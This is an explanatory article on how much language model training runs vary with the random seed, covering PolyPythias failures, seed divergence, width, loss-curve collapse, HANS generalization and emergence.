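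The cause may be fp16, a 16-bit format for storing numbers during training. According to a copy of EleutherAI's notes on Pythia at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, all the original models were trained in fp16 except the one with a billion weights. EleutherAI used a different format for that model because fp16 led to a loss spike late in training from which it did not recover. PolyPythias reuses the original code and settings, so the same problem may have affected the two runs at 410M. Nobody appears to have tested this by repeating those runs in the other format.

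Van der Wal and colleagues also flagged a run as an outlier if its final accuracy was more than 2 standard deviations from the mean of the ten runs for that size and task. They report that this picked out exactly seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. They call the rule a simple heuristic, and it is weak with ten runs because outliers inflate the standard deviation used to judge them.

Suppose eight runs score 50 and two score 40. The mean is 48, so the two low runs are 8 points below it. The squared distances from the mean add up to 8 × 2² + 2 × 8² = 160, and the sample standard deviation is √(160/9), or about 4.2. Each low run is 8/4.2 = 1.9 standard deviations from the mean, which is under the rule's threshold of 2, so the rule misses both. It would miss them at any score they shared, because moving them further away increases the standard deviation in proportion. Dividing by 10 instead of 9 puts them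 exactly 2 standard deviations from the mean, which still doesn't exceed the threshold. A single outlier among ten runs can be at most 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean.

The rule can also flag ordinary runs. If scores follow a bell curve, slightly over 2% will lie more than two sample standard deviations from the mean of their group of ten. Chance alone would then produce about four false alarms among the 160 scores at the four smaller sizes, but the paper reports none. A rule based on distance from the median would work better, since two bad runs hardly move the median. The loss record is better still, because it shows when a run went wrong.

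Failed runs also complicate the seed baseline. In the example above, a standard deviation of 4.2 describes neither the eight good runs, which are identical, nor the 10-point drop in the other two. Reporting the failure rate separately from the spread among successful runs is more informative. Leaving out the failures is reasonable for a claim about models that trained successfully, but not for a prediction about the next run.

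### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues also tested whether a failing run can be identified from its weights. They described each checkpoint by 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights and how much they vary. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a run passes through a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics and its own probabilities of leading to the others. They used five states for every model size. A training map shows which states a run visits and in what order.

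Ordinary runs moved through states 0 to 4 in order. The two outliers entered state 2 early, never reached state 3, jumped to state 4 and later returned to an earlier state. The jump came with a rise in the variance of the weights' singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. This variance then collapsed as performance fell. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the two runs' maps diverged from the rest long before their scores did.

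At 14M, runs moved from state 0 to state 1 at step 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 700 steps. At 410M, the average was step 18,000 and the standard deviation was 22,600 steps, even without the two outliers. The average times of the later transitions are more alike. The last one came at step 108,000 at 14M and step 114,000 at 410M. Some similarity is to be expected, though, because any five-state model of steadily drifting weights will divide training into successive stretches. The timing varies far more between seeds at 410M, so its distribution over seeds clearly doesn't transfer between the two sizes.

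To relate maps to scores, the researchers counted how many of each run's checkpoints fell in each of the five states, then used these counts in a linear regression to predict the run's final score, averaged over four tasks. They reported R², the share of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for. To try this across sizes, they fitted the hidden Markov model to a smaller size, used it to assign states to the 410M checkpoints, and predicted the 410M scores from the resulting counts.

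| Size used to define the states | R² for that size's own scores | R² for the 410M scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 31M | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 70M | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 160M | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 410M | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With only ten runs, R² can be large by chance. If k predictors are unrelated to the scores of n runs, the expected R² is k/(n − 1). The five counts for each run add up to 154, so four of them determine the fifth. That makes k 4 and the expected R² 4/9, or 0.44. The 70M and 160M results in the middle column are below this. If the errors are normally distributed, chance alone would produce an R² of 0.75 or more about 9% of the time, so even the 14M result is unconvincing. At the four sizes without failed runs, there is no good evidence that training maps predict scores.

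The values around 0.97 in the last column are far above 0.44, but they depend mainly on one run. The paper lists a number for each 410M run under the heading of regression coefficients, but these appear to be the scores predicted by the regression, because they add up to about zero and their squares reproduce the reported R². When the regression uses the 410M model's own states, the predicted score is −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. Seed 4 contributes about four-fifths of the sum of squares. Seed 3 is well within two standard deviations of the mean on this average, so it is puzzling that the outlier rule flagged it.

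A regression on such data can reach a high R² just by separating the failed runs from the rest. If maps and scores were unrelated, the run with the most unusual map would still have the lowest score one time in ten, and the two runs with the most unusual maps would be the two lowest-scoring runs one time in 45. Such a match is some evidence of a connection, but much less than an R² of 0.97 suggests. A run whose training broke down would also be expected to have both strange weights and poor scores.

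The cross-size results are also not predictions in the usual sense, because the researchers fitted the regression to the same scores it was supposed to predict and held back no runs for testing. The regression uses the 410M runs' own checkpoints, and the smaller models supply only the definitions of the states. The distinction between the weights of a healthy run and those of a failed one seems to transfer, at least from models of 31M and above. A proper test would fit the regression on some large runs and predict the scores of others, with enough failures in both groups to avoid depending on one seed.

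Van der Wal and colleagues had hoped to use the maps to stop bad runs early, but the regression needed data from at least the first 120,000 of each run's 143,000 steps to predict reliably. By that point a failing run has used 84% of its training steps, and checking for spikes in its loss takes less computation.

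## Differences between model sizes measured against differences between seeds

A multiple-choice test understates how much two PolyPythias runs differ because it records only each model's top-ranked option. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the runs' full next-token probabilities and tracks how the distance between seeds changes with model size.

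### A distance between two sets of predictions

Let p be the probabilities that one run gives to the possible next tokens of a text, and q those from another run. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q).

It is zero when the two runs give identical probabilities, and it grows as they move apart.

Suppose there were only two tokens, "cat" and "dog". One run gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Swapping the two runs gives 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. Both runs rank "cat" first, so they would give the same answer on a multiple-choice test.

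Fehlauer and colleagues average the divergence over pairs of runs and over many contexts. They prefer it to a correlation, which can mislead in both directions. Two untrained models make almost identical predictions because each gives every token nearly the same probability, but the small random differences between tokens don't correlate across the models. Conversely, if two models base their predictions only on how common each token is, those predictions correlate almost perfectly even when one model spreads its probabilities more evenly than the other.

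### Four phases of training

The researchers used five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes and looked at checkpoints spaced by doublings, up to step 128,000. They found four phases:

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Give every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learn how common each token is, whatever the context |
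| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Begin to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models and stays roughly level in the smallest | Make better use of long contexts |

Because of the spacing of the checkpoints, the boundaries are accurate only to within a factor of about two.

The runs come together in the second phase because token frequencies are much the same for every seed. In the third phase they move apart, which is more surprising because the loss falls throughout training, so they are also getting closer to the data. This is possible if they improve in different ways. Suppose a token's true probability in some context is 0.9. Two runs that both give it 0.5 agree with each other, but both are far too low. If one later gives it 0.8 and the other 0.95, both have improved, but they no longer agree.

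In the fourth phase, larger models trained from different seeds reconverge faster than smaller ones. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they were before it began. We should expect some reconvergence from any models that predict well, because two models that matched the data's true probabilities exactly would also match each other. The smallest models evidently don't get close enough to those probabilities to reconverge.

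The cause of the turn at step 2,000 is uncertain. The turn coincides with a rise in how much the models gain from a longer context, which is a sign that they have formed induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. But the learning rate also stops rising around this step, which they acknowledge could distort the phases.

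The two larger models use lower learning rates than the others, which also makes the effect of size harder to isolate. But learning rate can't explain all of the differences, because a regression in the paper finds that the 14M, 31M and 70M models converge to different degrees even though they have the same learning rate and number of layers. Width therefore seems to have its own effect.

The pattern also appears outside the original setting. The researchers saw broadly the same phases when they calculated the divergence over pairs of sentences from BLiMP, the grammar test, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. The MultiBERTs also showed the last two phases, but they have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so the researchers could not check for the earlier ones.

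### Which words the seeds disagree about

The average over all tokens doesn't show how widely divergence varies between them. In the paper's list of examples, the highest divergence (2.87, for "LEY") is more than 200 times the lowest (0.013, for "ptions").

Models trained from different seeds agree best on common tokens and on function words, such as determiners, prepositions and pronouns. They agree much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, finished models are further apart than untrained ones. Even at 410M, the runs end training about as far apart on nouns as they began, or further, although they come closer together on verbs. The runs also agree closely on tokens to which the finished model assigns a probability of almost 1. Divergence is higher on tokens with a probability below one half, but it is similar for all of them, however unlikely they are.

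When a researcher compares a small model with a large one, the baseline variation between seeds is therefore much smaller for how the models use prepositions than for which nouns they predict.

These results come from only 4,662 tokens of text, slightly more than two of Pythia's training windows. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, so the number of independent contexts is smaller still. The frequency result may also be less clear than it looks. The main text says that the researchers counted tokens in the Pile's validation set, but the appendix says that they used their own sample. In a sample this small, many tokens that occur once are not rare in English.

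Five seeds give ten pairs of runs, and each run appears in four of them, so one odd run can affect the average considerably. The chosen seeds were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 is one of the two failed runs at 410M. The preprint gives limited computing power as the reason for using only five seeds and doesn't mention the failure. If seed 3 were twice as far from the other four runs as they are from each other, the average divergence at 410M would be 40% too high. This error would make the largest model look less convergent than it is, so the paper is probably still right that larger models reconverge more, and the difference between 410M and the smaller sizes may be larger than it reports. The study doesn't show whether the trend continues above 410M.

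The study also measures distances only between runs of the same size. All Pythia models use the same tokens, so one could calculate the divergence between a 14M run and a 410M run in the same way and compare it with the divergence between seeds at each size. That would test directly whether size affects predictions more than the seed does.

### Separating width from starting weights

Two years earlier, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues had compared networks of different widths in this way in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They trained image classifiers and language models using the maximal update parameterization (μP), which adjusts starting weights and learning rates to the width so that the network's internal vectors change by about the same amount during training at every width.

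A narrow network can do worse than a wide one because its particular starting weights were unlucky, or because narrow networks do worse whatever their starting weights. To separate these causes, researchers trained several networks at each width on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights, and averaged the networks' outputs. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between runs and leaves the error they share.

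Mean squared error across seeds splits exactly into the squared error of the average prediction and the variance between seeds. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three narrow networks with different starting weights predict 6, 7 and 8. Their squared errors are 16, 9 and 4, with a mean of 9.67. Their average prediction is 7, which has a squared error of 9, so the differences in starting weights account for only 0.67. If a single wide network predicts 9, its squared error is 1, and averaging more narrow networks like these will not match it.

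Vyas and colleagues found that the variance due to starting weights was inversely proportional to width, so doubling the width halves the variance and cuts the standard deviation by about 30%. But an average over many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, and most of the gap came from error that the narrow networks shared. In their loss graphs, the gaps between narrow and wide networks are clearly visible even though the error bars for starting weights are too small to see, so the loss differs more between widths than between seeds.

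The gaps between model sizes shrink as networks get wider, but harder tasks require more width before the gaps become small. On CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million small synthetic images, networks with 128 channels per layer already had almost the same loss curve as wider ones. This took about 512 channels on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, and a width of about 4,000 on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. As width increased, predictions for individual images and words also approached those of the widest network. The widest PolyPythias model has a width of 1,024, so the Wikitext figure suggests that all five sizes are in the range where width still matters. This is only a rough guide, since the Wikitext models had four layers and were trained to fill in masked words in a single pass through the text.

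The rule that variance falls with width also has exceptions. When the researchers trained networks repeatedly on a small set of images with half the labels wrong, the variance was much larger, and some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones. The rule applies only to runs that train normally, and in PolyPythias the only runs that failed were at the largest size.

### Loss curves that collapse onto one another

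Vyas and colleagues gave every width the same amount of training and caution that their results don't cover the case where training time grows with width. Developers usually train larger models on more data. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied this case with transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters that predicted the pixels of CIFAR-5m images or the moves in chess games. They trained each size for its compute-optimal time, meaning that no other size could reach a lower loss with the same computation.

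Larger models train for longer and reach a lower loss, so their raw loss curves don't coincide. To compare them, the researchers replace training time with x, the fraction of training completed. They then subtract L₀, an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach, and divide by the run's own final value:

rescaled loss at x = (loss at x − L₀) / (final loss − L₀).

Suppose L₀ is 2. A small model with a loss of 3.5 halfway through training and 3 at the end has a rescaled loss at halfway of (3.5 − 2)/(3 − 2) = 1.5. A large model with a loss of 2.75 at halfway and 2.5 at the end has a rescaled loss of (2.75 − 2)/(2.5 − 2) = 1.5, so the two have made the same relative progress. In the experiments, the rescaled curves for all model sizes overlapped almost exactly, which Qiu and colleagues call collapse.

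They show that collapse follows from a common formula for how loss depends on training time and size. With a constant learning rate and suitable units, the average loss of a model with p parameters after t tokens is close to

L₀ + 1/tᵃ + 1/pᵇ.

The amount of computation is proportional to t × p. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of computation gives 1/tᵃ = r/pᵇ at the end of training, where r = b/a. At fraction x of training, the first term is 1/xᵃ times its final value, so the rescaled loss is

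(r/(xᵃpᵇ) + 1/pᵇ) / (r/pᵇ + 1/pᵇ) = (r/xᵃ + 1) / (r + 1).

The number of parameters cancels out, so every size has the same curve. A declining learning rate changes the shape of the curve, but by nearly the same factor at every size.

The researchers then compared the collapse deviation with the noise floor. The collapse deviation is the standard deviation of the rescaled curves over all sizes and seeds, divided by their mean. The noise floor is the standard deviation of the loss above L₀ among seeds of one size, divided by its mean. With a constant learning rate, the two were about equal. When the learning rate declined to zero, the collapse deviation was below the noise floor for up to the last half of training. This result is the basis for the claim that differences between sizes can be smaller than differences between seeds.

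However, the two measures aren't directly comparable, because the collapse deviation uses curves divided by each run's own final loss and the noise floor doesn't. Suppose two runs of the same size are 2% above and 2% below the average loss, both at the end of training and shortly before it. They differ by 4% in the noise floor calculation, but dividing each run by its own final loss removes the difference. At the end of training, the collapse deviation is always zero because every rescaled curve ends at 1. Qiu and colleagues explain this and note that dividing by the average final loss instead would bring the collapse deviation back up to the noise floor.

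The collapse deviation includes variation between sizes as well as between seeds. If it only matches the noise floor on comparable terms, size can add very little to it. In that case, the shape of the loss curve transfers between these sizes about as well as it transfers between seeds. This doesn't apply to the final loss, which the rescaling removes.

Collapse also requires a suitable training procedure. When the researchers used one learning rate for all widths of a simpler network, the curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical. The chess models' curves also separated when training time increased too quickly with model size.

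In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to ordinary text and to models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that curves collapse if all sizes have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same optimizer timescale, which is roughly the fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its updates. Pythia doesn't meet the second condition because it trains every size on the same 300 billion tokens. One therefore shouldn't expect the PolyPythias loss curves to collapse, and a mismatch between them would not show that small models in general are poor testbeds.

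Bergsma and colleagues leave estimates of seed uncertainty to future work, so their results don't test how differences between model sizes compare with seed noise. They do show that a small model's loss curve can help find when a problem began in a larger model's training. When they trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model, its loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. Comparing its loss curve with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had begun at about 60%, when the job restarted on different hardware allocations. The cause was a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss.

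### Baselines for loss and for individual predictions

If seed spread shrinks as models grow, a spread measured at one size can't serve as the baseline for another. Suppose some score has a standard deviation of 0.4 points among small runs and 0.1 among large ones. The difference between one small run and one large run then has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.1²), or 0.41, and almost all of it comes from the small model. Using the large model's spread at both sizes would give 0.14 and make many chance differences look real. In such a case, the most useful extra runs are also the cheapest. (A later section considers what a shrinking spread means for the argument that a result which varies between seeds cannot transfer.)

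The baseline also depends on what the researcher measures. Loss is an average over many tokens, so most disagreements between seeds cancel out, which makes loss sensitive to differences between model sizes. A small model's raw loss clearly differs from a large one's, but in a well-scaled family the difference is regular enough that a simple rescaling reduces it to about the level of seed noise.

No such rescaling is available for individual predictions. The smallest PolyPythias models differ from each other as much after training as before it, and most of that difference comes from the rare and meaningful words that researchers often care about. The probability that one 14M run gives to a particular noun is a poor predictor of the probability that another 14M run gives it, and there is little reason to expect it to predict a 410M run's probability any better.

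## Runs with equal test scores that generalize differently

Most differences between seeds on individual words cancel out in an average, but not when one rule decides many answers and only some runs have learned it. A run that has learned the rule and one that hasn't can get the same score on an ordinary test but very different scores on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Researchers call a model's behaviour on such inputs its out-of-distribution generalization.

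### One hundred fine-tunings of one BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one released copy of BERT 100 times to see whether the runs would generalize differently on ordinary English. Others had seen this only in artificial tasks whose training sets deliberately left out certain cases.

The task was natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training pairs came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs.

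All 100 runs began with the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, which set the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. The results therefore show only the variation that comes from the fine-tuning seed. McCoy and colleagues expected that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation. That fits the MultiBERTs results, where measured gender bias depended more on the pretraining seed than on the seed of the network on top.

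The runs were nearly alike on new MNLI questions. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the questions on average. Of the 9,815 questions, all 100 runs answered the same 6,526 correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

The researchers then gave the same models HANS, a test that targets shortcuts a model could pick up from MNLI. One of these is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its own words. Take this pair:

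- Premise: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctor.

The hypothesis doesn't follow, because in the premise the doctor is the one visiting. But every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that relies on shared words will label the pair "entailment". The same shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The tourists by the actor called the authors" and the hypothesis is "The tourists called the authors". HANS includes both kinds of pair and counts "contradiction" and "neutral" as one answer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

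The runs did well on nearly all pairs where the shortcuts work. They varied most on pairs like the doctor and the lawyer, where shared words are misleading. HANS has five types of these:

| Type of premise | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped, as above | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
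| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| In the passive voice | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| All five types together | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |

MNLI scores spanned 1.2 points across 100 runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The standard deviation on the misleading pairs was about fifty times as large.

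A single fine-tuning run of BERT could have produced a model that gets every example with swapped subject and object wrong, or one that gets two-thirds of them right, and the MNLI score would not have shown which. Even the best run was only modestly above chance, so none of the 100 had reliably learned to tell who did what to whom. The runs differed in how heavily they relied on the shortcut. All of them failed on passive sentences, so a test can be far from the training data without producing any spread between seeds.

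McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, sets of weights that no small change would improve, and that the seed determines which one a run ends up in. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding that supports this. Researchers divided the 100 models into a group that did relatively well on the misleading pairs and a group that failed badly, and found that the two groups lay in separate basins of the loss. Two models are in separate basins when a region of high loss lies between their sets of weights.

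The two groups' scores must be closer together than the extremes of 5% and 55%. If every run had scored at one extreme or the other, the standard deviation would have been about 25 points, but it was 12. Most runs therefore scored in between.

### Why ordinary test scores hide the difference

MNLI's test questions come from the same source as its training questions, so a shortcut that works on most of the training data also works on most of the test. A model that relies on it therefore loses few points. The small differences in MNLI scores between runs are also a poor guide to which runs are better, because they come largely from luck on individual questions.

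Suppose a test has 100 questions. Every run gets 80 of them right and has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 20. The average score is 90%, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25), or 2.2 points. One run might score 95% and another 85%. The run with 95% got 15 of the 20 uncertain questions right by chance, and its expected score on a new test of the same kind is 90%, the same as every other run's.

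*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* tested whether training runs of an image classifier that score well on some test images also score well on others. It used 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs with the best scores on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. The best run on one half was not above average on the other.

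The paper also estimates how much accuracy would vary between seeds on an unlimited supply of test images. For a large test,

true variance ≈ variance of test scores − (average variance per question) / (number of questions).

The variance per question measures how unpredictable it is whether a run gets that question right. If a fraction p of runs get it right, the variance is p(1 − p). In the example with 100 questions, it is 0.25 for the 20 uncertain questions and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.05. Dividing by the number of questions gives 0.0005, which equals the variance of the test scores, so the true variance is zero.

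The standard deviation of CIFAR-10 scores across seeds was 0.149 points on the actual test set but only an estimated 0.033 points on an unlimited set of test images. A larger test set would therefore remove most of this spread. The part it would remove is the cell noise in Owen's formula.

The same seems to be true of much of the variation on MNLI. Two of the fine-tuned BERTs gave different labels to 6.9% of the questions, or about 677. If chance alone decided which run was right on each of these, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of √677, or about 26 questions. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.19 points for a single run, compared with the estimated total of 0.24.

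Luck on individual questions can't explain how much the HANS scores vary between runs. Even if the subject-object type had only 100 questions and each run had an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, the standard deviation would be 5 points, but it was 17. A run's answers must be correlated, so that a run that gets one swapped pair wrong tends to get others wrong. In the extreme case, half of all runs have learned a rule and answer all 100 questions correctly, while the other half get them all wrong. Each question still has a 50% chance of a correct answer, but the standard deviation is 50 points, and adding more questions of the same type will not reduce it.

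The finding that lucky seeds have no real advantage also depends on long training. When the image classifiers made only four passes through their data instead of 64, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 on unlimited images, so nearly all of the spread reflected real differences between the networks. Language models typically see most of their pretraining data only once or a few times, so their seeds may be less interchangeable than those of a fully trained image classifier.

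### Seed spread under distribution shift

The same paper trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and tested them on five sets of images. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set meant to resemble the original one, while the last three sets differ from the training images on purpose. With the noise from the finite tests removed, the estimated standard deviations were:

| Test images | Standard deviation between seeds |
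|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The spread between seeds is about seven times as large on ImageNet-Sketch as on the original test, but at 0.257 points it is still tiny compared with 12 points on the misleading HANS pairs. A shift in the data increases the spread by an amount that depends on the test. HANS pairs are designed so that a shortcut fails on a whole category at once. A set of unfamiliar images may contain many unrelated difficulties, and a run that does badly on some of them can do well on others.

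Scores on the original test barely predicted scores on the shifted ones. Of the ten pairs of test sets, only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, were noticeably correlated, with an R² of 0.14. For every other pair, R² was below 0.01. Choosing the run with the best original test score would therefore do almost nothing to improve performance on shifted images. A run's score on one shifted set also barely predicts its score on another, unless the two sets differ from the training data in a similar way.

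The paper fine-tuned BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT-Large has about three times as many weights as BERT-Base. The test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large. Removing the test noise lowered these estimates to 0.21 and 2.08, so the real differences between seeds were about ten times as large for BERT-Large.

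The spread between seeds does not always fall as models get larger. A researcher who used BERT-Base runs as the seed baseline for BERT-Large would badly underestimate how much a single BERT-Large run can deviate. In PolyPythias, however, larger models trained from different seeds made more similar predictions than smaller ones did.

The size of BERT-Large may not be the direct cause of its instability. Other researchers have proposed reducing the instability by raising the learning rate gradually at the start, training longer at a lower rate and correcting a detail of the optimizer. If these changes work, the wide spread between runs is specific to one fine-tuning recipe, which works more reliably on the smaller model.

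### Two rules that fit the same training data

Results on HANS show that models trained with different seeds can generalize differently to new kinds of input, but MNLI is too varied to show why a particular run generalized as it did. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied a simpler task in which they could control exactly what the training data supported. They trained small six-layer transformers with a vocabulary of 72 words to turn statements into questions.

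English forms a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this result:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires working out how the parts of the sentence fit together.

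The two rules form different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't", which belongs to the clause about singing, and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

Every question in the training data and the ordinary test fits both rules, so a model can score 100% on that test with either rule. The out-of-distribution test contains only sentences on which the rules disagree, so a model scores 100% if it always uses the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always uses the linear one.

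Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each data mix, and every run got a perfect score on the ordinary test. The mixes differed in a second task, in which the model copies a statement. Because copying involves no choice between the two rules, these statements can have structures that the training questions can't.

Some of the copied statements were centre-embedded, meaning a clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". The others were right-branching, meaning any extra clause comes at the end. A model can often predict the verb of a right-branching sentence from the words just before it. In a centre-embedded sentence, it has to keep track of a subject that may be many words back, and Qin and colleagues argue that this encourages it to represent sentence structure.

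| Statements in the copying task | Outcome on the out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|
| None | No seed learned the hierarchical rule |
| All right-branching | Neither rule, with accuracy near 25%, about the level of random guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0% for every seed (linear rule) |
| 10% right-branching, 90% centre-embedded | Stable runs split between 0% and 100%, while others never settled |
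| All centre-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

Very small changes in the data can have large effects. Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded statements left the models without a consistent rule. Adding 1% of right-branching statements to an otherwise centre-embedded set made the hierarchical rule noticeably less likely.

The data determines how likely each outcome is, and with mixed data the seed determines which outcome a particular run gets. The same training procedure can produce one run that ends at 0% and another that ends at 100%. The spread between seeds therefore depends on the data as well as the model. A researcher who measured it on a uniform data set would find almost no spread, and might wrongly expect the same stability on a mixed one.

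### Runs that never settle

Many runs on mixed data did not settle on either rule. Their scores on the ordinary test stayed perfect, but their out-of-distribution accuracy swung up and down until training ended. Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and measured the average absolute change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A run that scored 20%, 80%, 30% and 90% at four checkpoints would have changes of 60, 50 and 60 points, an average of about 57.

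On every data mix, runs with little change ended at either 0% or 100%, while runs with larger changes ended in between. An intermediate score therefore usually came from a model still moving between the two rules, not from one that had settled on a mixture of them. The two clusters were clear only after Qin and colleagues set the unstable runs aside.

Setting unstable runs aside helps to show what the stable solutions are, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict the next run, because they can't know in advance whether it will be stable. Even after a run has finished, an unstable model's score depends on the step at which training happened to stop. Scoring the model at several checkpoints would reveal this problem, but adding more test questions would not.

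The variety of the training data also affected stability. Qin and colleagues used only centre-embedded statements and varied the number of different sentence structures among them. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the models had memorised particular structures and did not apply a rule to unfamiliar ones. With 5 to 20, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. They found the same three ranges in data that favoured the linear rule.

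The spread between seeds need not fall steadily as the training data becomes more varied. It can be small when the data is too uniform for a model to learn a rule from, large when the data is moderately varied, and small again once the data is varied enough. A low spread doesn't show that the models have learned the intended rule, because all 50 runs may have memorised their data, or all may have learned the wrong rule.

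The models are tiny and trained on artificial sentences, and Qin and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger models or to models that learn many tasks at once. The experiment does show that training runs can all score perfectly on a test and still behave in opposite ways elsewhere.

### When size changes the share of runs that succeed

Models sometimes appear to gain an ability suddenly as they get larger, scoring near zero at several sizes and then well at the next. Researchers call this emergence and disagree about its cause. Some think a model needs a certain size before it can learn the ability. Others blame the way tests are scored, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make steady progress look like a jump.

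Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose instead that near the model size where an ability appears, each run either learns it or doesn't, and size changes the proportion of runs that do. Most researchers train one model per size, so they observe only one run's outcome at each size.

Suppose that every successful run scores 90 and every failed run scores 0, and that larger models succeed more often:

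| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 30% | 27 |
| 3 | 50% | 45 |
| 4 | 70% | 63 |
| 5 | 90% | 81 |

The average rises by 18 points at each step, but no run scores 45. Although the success rate changes smoothly, a researcher who trains one model per size will see a series of zeros and nineties. There is about a 57% chance that the series contains a single jump from 0 to 90 and no drop. The jump is most likely to come just before size 3 or size 4. There is also a 41% chance that the score falls at least once as size increases.

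At size 3, the standard deviation between seeds is 45 points, as large as the average. As with the failed PolyPythias runs, it is more informative to report the share of runs that succeed and the typical score of a successful run, either of which can change with size without the other.

Zhao and colleagues tested this idea by training small transformers to add long numbers. To make the task easier, they had the models write the answer backwards and gave them hints about which digits belong together. They trained the models on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers with 40. They trained 200 seeds at each size, making the models larger by adding either layers or attention heads per layer, which widens the network.

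At many sizes, the scores fell into a low cluster and a high one. The most common score jumped sharply at a certain size, but the average rose more smoothly. The researchers counted a run as successful if it scored above 20%. Both the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually through that jump.

They also trained 250 seeds at each size on a counting task and traced individual seed numbers across sizes. One seed number gave a nearly straight curve, and another gave a curve with an abrupt jump. These two were the most extreme of the 250, chosen to show the range. Sharing a seed number doesn't link runs of different sizes, so each curve is a set of separate draws, one per size, as in the example above.

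On the counting task, making the network wider sometimes lowered the average score because a smaller share of runs succeeded. The average among successful runs did not fall. A researcher looking only at the overall average might have wrongly concluded that wider models count less well when they succeed.

On the addition task, no run generalized to longer numbers at the smallest sizes. The high cluster appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or two heads per layer. Models with a single layer never generalized, however wide they were, even though they had perfect accuracy on numbers of the trained length. Zhao and colleagues take the size at which the high cluster first appears as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes.

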